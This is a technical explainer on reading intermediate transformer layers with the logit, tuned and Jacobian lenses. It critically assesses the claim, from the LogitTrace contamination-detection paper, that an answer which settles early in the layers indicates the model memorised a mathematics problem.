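# Early answers in the layers of a transformer as a sign of memorisation

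## What it means for a model to settle on an answer early

A large language model computes its output in a fixed sequence of steps called layers, and researchers can inspect the computation between layers to see which answer ranks highest at that point. On some questions the final answer ranks first from the middle of the network onward, while on others the top answer changes several times and settles only near the end. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this difference reflects memory, and that early settling is a sign that a problem appeared in the training data. Whether this is right depends largely on what "settling" and "memory" mean, since people use both words in several senses.

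### The output step and the logit lens

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

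Inside the network, text takes the form of vectors, that is, lists of numbers. The model looks up a starting vector for each token (1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2) and passes it through the layers, of which that model has 48. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. The running vector at a position is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum, here slightly abbreviated:

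$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the updates from layer $k$.

After the last layer the model converts the residual stream into probabilities. The logit lens applies that same conversion to a vector from the middle of the network:

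$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the vector gives one score, or logit, per token. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one. The result, $p_\ell$, is a probability for every token, as if the computation had stopped at layer $\ell$. At the last layer the formula should return the model's real output, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports checking this for every prompt. Some papers print the formula without Norm. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) explain that it should be kept because training fits $W_U$ to normalised vectors.

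The technique comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to GPT-2. The readings moved towards the final output over the layers and often came close to it long before the last one. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor" and later ones were the correct "oregressive". The lens gives only a partial view, because a vector can hold information that no ranking of tokens shows.

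### An eight-layer example

Suppose the logit lens gives the following top tokens for an eight-layer model in two runs that both end with the answer "7".

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast run | the | the | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Slow run | the | the | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Each row is a simple layer trajectory, the sequence of readings from the first layer to the last. A trajectory can also track a number, such as the probability of "7". The opening "the" is realistic. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read the layers of four open models with a tuned lens. This is a logit lens with a small correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. In one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens was the top prediction at layer 1 more than 75% of the time, compared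 with about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early predictions.

The commitment layer is the first layer from which the favoured answer stays the same until the output:

$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : \text{the top token of } p_k \text{ is the top token of } p_L \text{ for every } k \geq \ell\}$$

with $L$ the last layer. In the fast run it is layer 4 and in the slow run layer 7. Correctness plays no part in the definition. A model that favours "9" from layer 3 onwards and outputs "9" has a commitment layer of 3.

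First appearance is the earliest layer at which the final answer ranks first, even if another token later overtakes it. In the two runs above, it coincides with the commitment layer. If the slow run had a "7" at layer 2, so that it went the, 7, 3, 3, 9, 3, 7, 7, first appearance would drop to layer 2 while commitment stayed at layer 7. A leading token can lose its place in real networks too. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the lens for non-specialists, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of a twelve-layer model, gives figures for a rough estimate of how often this happens to correct answers. Over 204,800 tokens of text, the correct next token ranked first at some depth for 47% of them, but the model's final accuracy was 39%, so the correct token was overtaken in about 8% of cases. The paper calls first appearance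 "first lock-in", a misleading name because the answer can still change afterwards.

The same confusion affects settling depth, a measure introduced in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They compute how far each layer's probabilities lie from the final ones, keep a running minimum of that distance, and record the first layer at which the minimum falls below a threshold. The distance itself first falls below the threshold at that same layer, so the measure is not the strict notion of settling they describe. A token whose probabilities come close to the final ones at layer 10 and then move away for fifteen layers still gets a settling depth of 10. Using the first crossing rather than the last sometimes makes little difference. Gupta and colleagues recorded both for predicted tokens crossing a rank threshold, and the overall pattern was similar. But that result is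 about averages, and a claim about memory has to hold for single questions.

High confidence is different again, because it depends on how large the top probability is, not on which token has it. At layer 4 of the fast run, "7" might lead with 12%, just ahead of "3" and "9", and reach 95% only at layer 8. In *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" takes the lead after "Abraham" at the first layer, and part of the last layer then slightly lowers its probability. Chen and colleagues measured settling and confidence on the same outputs and compared both with accuracy. For the model Qwen3-30B-Thinking on problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose with the share of late-settling tokens (a correlation of 0.91) and fell as average log-probability, a standard measure of confidence, rose (−0.80). Each correlation rests on only five groups of answers, so the exact values mean little, but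 the two measures can evidently correlate with accuracy in opposite directions.

Some published "decision layers" describe sets of questions rather than single questions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal took sets of 100 multiple-choice questions and looked for the layer at which the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves most. They found it at layer 18 of 32 in a Llama model for three of four question sets, and at layer 32 of 40 in a Granite model, also for three of four. On one of the Llama sets, the eventual choice had an average rank of 1.52 after that improvement. An average of 1 would mean that every question had settled, but many had not.

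Even with a fixed definition, how early a model appears to settle depends on the method used to read its layers. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of layers, counting back from the last, over which the reading continuously matches the model's top token. Ordinary lenses gave at most 11%, while a more elaborate method gave about 82% on the same two models.

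### What counts as memorisation

In the simplest sense, memorisation means reproducing training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects the definitions in use. A common test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest word for word; looser versions accept near copies. An exact copy does not prove memorisation, since a model can complete a stock phrase or a counting sequence that it never stored. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) therefore sorts text into non-memorised, guessed and recalled.

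A model can also recall the answer to a problem from its training data without being able to recite the problem. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn facts from documents that they do not reproduce verbatim. The cleanest way to define this kind of memory is to compare a model trained with the item to one trained without it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ran a version of this comparison on four-way multiple-choice programming problems in which the correct option was arbitrary, so reasoning could not find it. Singh trained two variants of each model, each on the answers for half of the tasks, and tested both variants on all of the tasks. Exposure to the answers raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points from a baseline of about 25%, which is chance. Most of the gain remained when the tasks were paraphrased.

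Fitting a wrong label is rarer in practice but useful in experiments. Suppose a training set contains the question "3 + 4" with the recorded answer "9". After enough repetitions, a network may output "9" for that item, although everything else it has learned about addition favours "7". The stored answer then has to override a general rule, whereas a correct stored answer normally agrees with the rule. There is no obvious reason for the two cases to produce the same trajectory, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

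Memorising an item differs from relying on a misleading cue, a surface feature that went with an answer in training but does not determine it. A cue can affect answers to questions the model has never seen. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe one known example, a tendency to favour answer labels that are common words in the training text. Gupta and colleagues found a similar tendency when models judged whether a text was positive or negative. On average, the models favoured "positive" all the way to the last layer. On a positive text, such a default would look like early commitment to the right answer. In principle, the counterfactual test can distinguish the two by retraining the model without the item, which removes a memory of that item but not a habit learned from thousands of others.

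### Contamination and test scores

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. He et al. call it explicit when the test item still shares much of its wording with the training copy, and implicit when its effects persist after the item is paraphrased, translated or restructured. Contamination is a property of the data, so it does not by itself show that the model has memorised anything. As Singh points out, an item can appear in training without changing the model's behaviour.

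When memorisation does change a model's behaviour, scores stop measuring what they should. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. Every frontier model it tested could, for some tasks, reproduce either the original human-written fix or details of the problem statement word for word. Reciting old code is harmless in itself, but some of the hidden tests require a function name or parameter that the task description never mentions, and a model that trained on the fix may know it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. He et al. cite a starker case, in which training on paraphrased questions from the MMLU exam raised Llama 2's accuracy from around 50% to nearly 89%.

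Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, so they look for indirect signs of memorisation. One is a fall in accuracy when a question is reworded. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports average drops of 20 points in law and in ethics across six models when the questions took an indirect form. But accuracy may have dropped because indirect questions are harder. A sign inside the network would be useful because it could apply to a single question and might still appear when the question is paraphrased, though finding it requires access to the model's internal states.

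### The hypothesis and its three claims

The hypothesis can now take a more exact form. When a model has memorised the answer to a problem, that answer takes the lead in the early or middle layers and keeps it. When the model has not, evidence for the answer builds up gradually and the lead settles late. This contains three claims, and they need different evidence:

1. Trajectories on memorised and unmemorised problems differ (the descriptive claim).
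2. Memorisation causes the difference (the causal claim).
3. A trajectory can therefore reveal whether a model has memorised a given problem (the diagnostic claim).

The descriptive claim requires only a comparison of averages, and it could be true for reasons other than memorisation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that easy test items are more likely than hard ones to appear verbatim in training data. If models also settle early on easy questions, they will settle earlier on a contaminated set than on a clean one even if memorisation has no effect. To establish the causal claim, researchers have to hold the question fixed and change only the model's exposure to it, as Singh did for scores.

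The diagnostic claim is the converse, that early commitment indicates memorisation, and it can fail even where memorisation does cause early commitment. Suppose a model has memorised 100 of the 1,000 questions in a test. It commits early on 90% of the memorised questions and on 30% of the others, because those are easy or contain a helpful cue. Early answers then occur on 90 memorised questions and 270 others, so an early answer indicates memorisation one time in four, and removing every question with an early answer would discard 270 sound questions along with the 90 contaminated ones. Diagnosis can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the contaminated questions in one benchmark happen to be the easy ones, a detector of easiness will find them, but it will mislead its users on a benchmark where the contaminated questions are not the easy ones.

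## What a readout of an intermediate layer can and cannot show

Both the descriptive and the diagnostic claim depend on readings of intermediate layers. An answer can appear early because the reading method produces a good guess of its own, or late because the method cannot decode the vector. In either case, the commitment layer will be misleading, however carefully researchers choose their questions.

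### Why the logit lens works at all

Since every layer adds to the residual stream, the model's real output depends on the vector at layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add to it:

$$p_L = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)\Big)\right)$$

The logit lens is this formula without the sum. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, this sets the contribution of all remaining layers to zero. In fact the later layers do add something, so the lens works to the extent that their additions refine the ranking of tokens without overhauling it.

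The architecture doesn't guarantee that the unembedding matrix can decode intermediate vectors. *interpreting GPT* describes a network on which the lens would fail because every layer rotates the vector before doing anything else. The rotations would preserve all the information, and the network could still compute the same output, but applying the unembedding matrix to the intermediate vectors would produce nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 is not like this. A layer that adds to a vector leaves it in the same coordinates unless training favours a change. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

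Belrose and colleagues tested whether the layers of Pythia 6.9B gradually improve the prediction. At every layer, the update pointed towards a lower prediction error at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak (a cosine similarity of at most 0.05, where 1 is perfect) but far stronger than random vectors would give.

### Where it fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other open models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no plausible predictions from the lens before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the most recent input token rather than a continuation. Commitment layers measured with a logit lens in these models would therefore nearly all be late, regardless of the questions.

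Even where the readings look sensible, they can lean towards some tokens and away from others. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens at layer $\ell$ and once for the final output, and computed the divergence between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{bias}_\ell = \sum_{v} \bar{p}_L(v)\, \log_2 \frac{\bar{p}_L(v)}{\bar{p}_\ell(v)}$$

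Here $\bar{p}_L(v)$ is the average final probability of token $v$ and $\bar{p}_\ell(v)$ is its average probability under the lens. Averaging cancels out errors that go in different directions on different predictions, leaving only consistent bias. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits. A lens that gave every token one sixteenth of its proper probability, and put the rest on tokens the model almost never outputs, would have a bias of 4 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure, despite the models' very different sizes.

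The paper gives two causes. First, the updates that the lens leaves out do not average to zero, so the lens drops a constant that the output step relies on. Second, the coordinates drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, for instance, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with values so extreme that they dominate the statistics of every vector after that layer.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens has one correction for each cause:

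$$\hat{p}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the missing constant, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. Training leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise the average divergence between the final output and the reading:

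$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_L \,\|\, \hat{p}_\ell\right)\right]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output, right or wrong, so its training does not reward learning facts that the model lacks, as training a classifier on correct answers might. Across the models tested, its readings were far less biased and closer to the final output than those of the logit lens, including on models where the logit lens had failed.

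A lens could still predict the output well by relying on features that the model ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's prediction. They removed each direction by setting the vector's component along it to its average value, then removed the same directions inside the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the output (a rank correlation of 0.89), and none mattered to the lens alone.

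In a further test on Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the components along the ten most important directions with values from a different text. They then measured whether the reading and the final output shifted in the same way as well as by similar amounts. The match improved with depth and was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

So the lens draws on information that affects the output, but the tests don't show how far the model has processed that information by the layer being read.

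### Reading an answer before the model has computed it

The documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software describes a reading as the best prediction possible from the vector at that layer, which is different from an answer the layer has already computed. Suppose a layer has encoded only that the question asks for the colour of a planet. If the usual answer in such contexts is "red", a well-trained lens should output "red", even though the model has not yet identified the planet.

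Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found something very like this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose layers they number from 0 to 100 by depth, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt where the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red", the logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The commitment layer, as defined, is therefore 38 under the tuned lens, which is before "Mars" appeared in the logit lens.

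The same team introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the trained $A_\ell$ with the average effect that a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer, measured over a thousand prompts. Which lens was most accurate depended on the task. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps most often, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. At predicting the model's next token, the tuned lens was best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network.

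In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input and so cannot carry information about the question. Gupta and colleagues found very common tokens in early layers with a tuned lens, but with a logit lens on the same layers, most top tokens came from outside the thousand most frequent. They attributed the logit lens result to that lens failing on early layers. They also tested their tuned lenses for an artificial preference for common tokens, and continued to use them. But if the constant accounts for as much of the difference between the lenses in their models as in Sonnet 4.5, an early common token may reflect language in general and nothing about the question.

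The tuned lens paper also contains an early version of the memorisation hypothesis. When Pythia 12B processes the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the readouts from early layers become very confident after "It was the best of times". Belrose and colleagues suggest that this reflects some memorisation, here in the sense of reproducing a text. They may be right, since the sentence is famous, but it also keeps repeating one pattern, and a model that merely continued the pattern would predict many of the same words.

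The choice of lens may matter less for simple judgements. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a layer-by-layer analysis of yes-or-no questions with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign that the choice affected its results, though it relied on a single training run. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that logit and tuned lenses agreed in at least 99.2% of cases on whether a model favoured the correct answer. But each tuned lens was trained on only 30 examples, which may be too few to make it behave differently from a logit lens.

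### Four inferences that a readout does not support

An answer that is unreadable at one position may still be present elsewhere in the network. In one example from *interpreting GPT*, the text contains "when people say plasma" and later "when people say" again. GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but at that position the word ranks poorly until the last few layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stays unusually readable through the layers, so the information is in the network all along and the model retrieves it late.

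*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a second prompt, written so that the model will put the vector's content into words. Over 8,864 reasoning steps, the two methods agreed about three quarters of the time on whether the model favoured the correct answer. Whenever they disagreed at mid-depth, only Patchscopes found the correct answer. The lens may not have missed the answer in all of these cases, since Patchscopes runs the vector through further layers, which could have computed the answer themselves. Still, because the lens can miss answers, a late commitment layer is weak evidence that a model has not memorised an answer.

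A model may not output the answer that can be read from its intermediate layers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models texts to classify, preceded by up to 40 worked examples. The examples were either all correct or consistently mislabelled, for instance with every positive review labelled "negative". Logit lens accuracy rose with depth in both cases until the middle of the network, then kept rising with correct examples but fell with mislabelled ones. In the open model GPT-J, the two accuracy curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

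With wrongly labelled examples, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 47.7% when the researchers zeroed everything after layer 16, and 37.4% when they ran the whole model. So for at least one text in ten, the correct label was ahead in the middle of the network but not at the end. (A label counts as ahead if its probability is above its own median for the dataset, even if it isn't the top token.) Late attention caused most of the drop by copying wrong labels from the examples. Zeroing only the late attention heads gave 47.6% accuracy, while zeroing only the late MLPs gave 38.0%. The effect varies a lot between models. In GPT-NeoX, zeroing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point, which is within the margin of error. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to find the same rise and fall in accuracy in BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens had not worked.

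The model may not use an early answer that survives to the end, because later layers may compute the answer again by another route. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing later in the model uses. Probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states, can therefore detect information that the model doesn't use, and this includes probes trained to detect contamination.

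A lens's predictions change across layers partly because the lens distorts later layers less, so the trajectory is not purely a record of a belief being updated on evidence. Belrose and colleagues argue that a rational belief should not move in a direction one can predict beforehand. If the lens gives "the" an average probability of 20% at layer 10, and the final output gives it 4%, then anyone who knows this can predict at layer 10 that the probability will fall on average.

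Some favoured tokens are not candidate answers. On a mental arithmetic prompt given to Sonnet 4.5, both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then "seven", which are the steps in working out 3² − 2. In the slow run of the eight-layer example, the "9" at layer 5 could be a rival answer that lost or a step on the way to "7", and we cannot tell which from the trajectory alone. Formatting tokens can also displace an answer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short stories about families and asked how two people were related. On the longest of the main test stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers and 10% at the last, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in.

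A token can also rank high in a readout just because it is common. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), by a self-described beginner, compares the logit and Jacobian lenses on GPT-2. At the first layer of the small model, the logit lens gave the model's eventual token a median rank of 43. Both lenses add a constant to each token's score that tracks how common the token is, and without it the median rank worsened to 910. The post's main result, that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer, is less informative because the main test was how well each lens recovers the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues report that their Jacobian lens is poor at that.

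The depth at which an answer becomes readable may not be directly comparable across models. Curth and colleagues found that family relations became readable about two thirds of the way through most models, but the exact depth varied by model family, from earliest in Phi-4 to latest in the Qwen2.5 models. They suspect that training determines how closely the middle layers line up with the output step, because the architectures are similar. If so, one model can seem to settle on an answer earlier than another without computing it any earlier.

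Their fine-tuning results are a bigger problem for the memorisation hypothesis. When they trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the relations became readable in much earlier layers. When they used LoRA, a lighter method that here adjusted only the attention weights, the models learned the task just as well, but the relations became readable at almost the same depth as before. The test stories used combinations of relations that were not in the training stories, so the earlier readings cannot come from memory of those items. Anyone who simulates contamination by fine-tuning a model on test questions and then compares it with the original risks mistaking this general shift for an effect of memory. Comparing trained and untrained items within the same fine-tuned model is safer.

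The choice of lens can change which questions seem to settle early, even for a single model. Belrose and colleagues computed commitment layers for Pythia 12B and compared them with the point in training at which the model's answer to each question stopped changing. On QQP, a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. Questions that the model learned late in training therefore tended to settle in later layers under the tuned lens but in earlier layers under the logit lens.

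Trajectories can still work as detectors. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice prompts, some with an added instruction to print a wrong answer, and trained outlier detectors on tuned lens trajectories from the normal prompts only. The better detector separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and scored 0.73 on ARC-Easy, which has science questions (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a simpler detector that measured how unusual the vector was at one middle layer matched both scores, and the trajectory detectors beat it on only one of nine tasks. Two kinds of input can differ throughout the network, so a trajectory that separates them is not necessarily the reason they differ.

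### Changing the computation instead of reading it

Researchers have to alter a layer's contents to find out what they do. Activation patching does this with three runs. In the example from *PatchLens*, the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris", and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the target prompt, but the researcher replaces the vector at one layer and position with the vector from the source run. If the output changes to "Paris", the source vector was enough to produce that answer in this setting.

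Curth and colleagues score such experiments by how much of the difference the patch restores:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{target}}}{d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{target}}}$$

where $d$ is the score of the source answer minus the score of the target answer, and negative values of $R$ count as zero. If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 in the source run, trails by 4 in the target run and leads by 2 after the patch, then $R = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75$. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the relevant information sits at each depth, without any need to translate a vector into words.

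A successful patch does not show whether the model recalled an answer or worked it out. Suppose a researcher copies a middle-layer vector from a run on a memorised question into a run on a different question, and the model then outputs the memorised answer. This shows that the vector carried the answer, but the patch would also have succeeded if the model had worked the answer out by that layer.

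Failed patches are harder to interpret, since the information may also be stored elsewhere. Curth and colleagues found that, in their fine-tuned models, patching "brother" into a story about an uncle worked much less well than patching "uncle" into a story about a brother. Information about the uncle had already spread to later words by the patched layer, and changing one vector could not undo that.

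Layer skipping removes a layer's update, so the vector passes through unchanged. Belrose and colleagues did this to each layer of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other made almost no difference to the model's average prediction error. The other layers may still contribute, because if two layers can do the same job, removing either one alone will have little effect. A layer can also matter greatly for a few difficult tokens without noticeably changing an average over ordinary text.

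Early exit cuts off all the layers after a chosen point and takes the reading there as the output. Halawi and colleagues describe the logit lens as a form of early exit, and their GPT-J result measures how well the model would do if it stopped early. If a model gives the same answer after 20 layers as after 32, the last 12 were not needed to reach it. The match does not show whether the full model relies on its layer-20 answer, or why 20 layers were enough. The question may simply have been easy. Engineers developed early exit to save computation because they had observed that easy inputs need fewer layers than difficult ones.

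## The LogitTrace experiments on contaminated mathematics problems

He and colleagues posted their paper in September 2025 under the name MemLens and later renamed the method LogitTrace. They study mathematics problems with numerical answers and try to detect when a model recalls the answer, even if it cannot recite the problem. Their method turns the model's layer trajectory on a problem into a small grid of numbers. They train a second, much smaller network to predict from the grid whether the problem was contaminated.

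### From a question to 24 numbers per layer

The prompt consists of "Problem:" and the question, followed on a new line by "Answer:". He and colleagues run the model on it once, before it has written any working, and take the residual stream after every layer at the position where the answer would begin. They convert each vector into token probabilities, as the logit lens does, but keep only the tokens for the digits 0 to 9 and rescale those to sum to one:

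$$q_\ell(d) = \frac{p_\ell(d)}{\sum_{d'=0}^{9} p_\ell(d')}$$

Here $p_\ell(d)$ is the probability at layer $\ell$ of the tokens that stand for digit $d$, so the reading can reveal at most how an answer starts. For example, a question in the paper's appendix about rotating a pentagon has the answer 72 degrees, so the relevant digit is 7. If an answer starts with a minus sign or a fraction command, there is no correct digit to detect.

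The rescaling also hides whether the model is about to output a digit. Suppose that at some layer "7" has a probability of 0.0009 and the other nine digits share 0.0001. After rescaling, "7" has a probability of 90%, although the layer gives 99.9% of its probability to non-digit tokens. An ordinary logit lens would show no sign of a numerical answer at that layer. Such cases are probably common in early layers, where the lens tends to favour fragments or very common words, so an early "commitment" in this method can be based on a tiny fraction of the total probability.

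The next quantity is the entropy of the ten rescaled values, a measure of how undecided the reading is:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_{d=0}^{9} q_\ell(d) \ln q_\ell(d)$$

If all ten digits are equally likely, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one digit has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the leading digit contributes 0.09 and the others contribute 0.41 in total, so the entropy is 0.50. Entropy falls as one digit becomes more likely than the others. He and colleagues also record the largest of the ten values, which makes twelve numbers per layer.

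They also record how much each of these twelve numbers changes from one layer to the next. If "7" goes from 0.15 to 0.60, the change is 0.45. This gives 24 sequences, or channels, across the layers of the network. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so each problem produces roughly 670 numbers.

Before classification, He and colleagues standardise each channel separately for each problem by subtracting its average over the layers and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the size of any rise in a digit's probability. For example, if "7" has the values 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12 over four layers, the standardised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and they are the same if it has 0.10, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90. The classifier's input therefore shows when a digit rose relative to its own average, but not whether it rose to 12% or to 90%. So the method can't be separating contaminated problems from clean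 ones by high confidence as such.

The classifier is a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the sequence of layers. After its three stages, each filter responds to seven consecutive layers. The network then averages the responses over all depths and produces a score for "contaminated" and another for "clean". Because of the averaging, the depth of a pattern affects the scores only through indirect signs, such as the number of layers for which a digit stays high. With the sizes that He and colleagues list, the network has about 79,000 adjustable weights, which is a lot for benchmarks with at most a few hundred problems each. They train on 80% of the problems and use the rest to choose the best of 15 passes through the data.

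It is unclear whether the readings include the model's final normalisation. The printed formula applies the unembedding matrix without it, and the step-by-step description in the appendix does not mention it. Leaving it out would matter because residual vectors tend to grow longer as layers add to them. Suppose a digit leads a rival by two logits after normalisation, which makes it 7.4 times as likely. If the raw vector is a quarter as long as the normalised one, the lead shrinks to half a logit and the digit is only 1.6 times as likely. Without normalisation, early layers would therefore look undecided and late ones decided on every question. The usual software for these models complicates this further by returning the last vector already normalised and the earlier ones raw. Omitting normalisation would make the measured depth of any commitment hard to interpret, but it could not by itself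 create a difference between contaminated and clean problems unless the two kinds of text also produce vectors of different lengths.

### How well the classifier separates the two groups

He and colleagues tested four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama 3.1-8B from Meta. The contaminated examples were benchmark problems whose text the model could complete successfully. The clean examples came from other benchmarks, including Minerva Math. To simulate implicit contamination, they also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rephrase the problems, make small changes to their wording and translate them into French, without changing any numbers or formulas.

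On Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier flagged 95.6% of the contaminated problems and 5.6% of the clean ones. He and colleagues contrast the classifier with three older kinds of detector, which search for shared wording between test items and training data, check whether a model can finish an item from its opening, or measure how probable the model finds the text. All three depend on the wording, and He and colleagues point out that these detectors often perform worse when someone rephrases the question.

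LogitTrace's detection rate on Qwen2.5-7B also fell, to 63.1% for rephrased problems and 20.0% for translated ones. This is hard to reconcile with the first version of the paper, where He and colleagues conclude that the signals are stable under rephrasing. With translated problems, the model may no longer recall the answer in French, which would leave little to detect, or it may recall the answer while the classifier misses it because the trajectory has changed. A detector that responded to benchmark style would show the same drop, because translation removes much of what makes a benchmark's English recognisable.

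Even the result on unaltered problems looks less impressive once contaminated items are rare. Take a test of 1,000 problems, 100 of them contaminated:

| | Contaminated (100) | Clean (900) | Share of flagged items that are contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 95.6 flagged | 50.4 flagged | 65% |
| Rephrased | 63.1 flagged | 50.4 flagged | 56% |
| Translated | 20.0 flagged | 50.4 flagged | 28% |

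The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 5.6% for the altered problems. With the original wording, a user who discarded every flagged item would lose about 50 uncontaminated problems while removing 96 contaminated ones. If half of the test were contaminated, about 94% of the flagged items would be contaminated. A detector that scores well on an evenly mixed set can therefore still be a poor basis for deciding whether a single problem is contaminated.

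He and colleagues also trained classifiers on only some of the network's layers. They report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of contaminated items that the classifier flags and the share of flagged items that are contaminated.

| Layers the classifier could see | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 68.7% | 64.5% |
| First half | 81.4% | 75.8% |
| All | 95.2% | 88.9% |

He and colleagues conclude from this that "early layers already encode strong memorization cues". But on a set that is half contaminated, a detector that flags every problem gets an F1 of 66.7%, because it catches all the contaminated problems and is right half the time. The full-depth F1 for Qwen2.5-7B, along with its detection and false-alarm rates, is consistent with a roughly even split. If they calculated F1 for the contaminated class, as is usual, then the first third of the layers gave them almost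 no usable information. Most of it appears in the later layers, and on both models the second half of the network adds more than 13 points to F1.

These results count only partly against early commitment. The hypothesis requires a digit to take the lead early and keep it, but a classifier that sees only the first nine layers has no information about whether the lead lasts, so it cannot distinguish an early decision from an early fluctuation. The results do rule out the stronger idea that memory leaves a distinctive mark in the early layers that researchers could read without examining the later ones.

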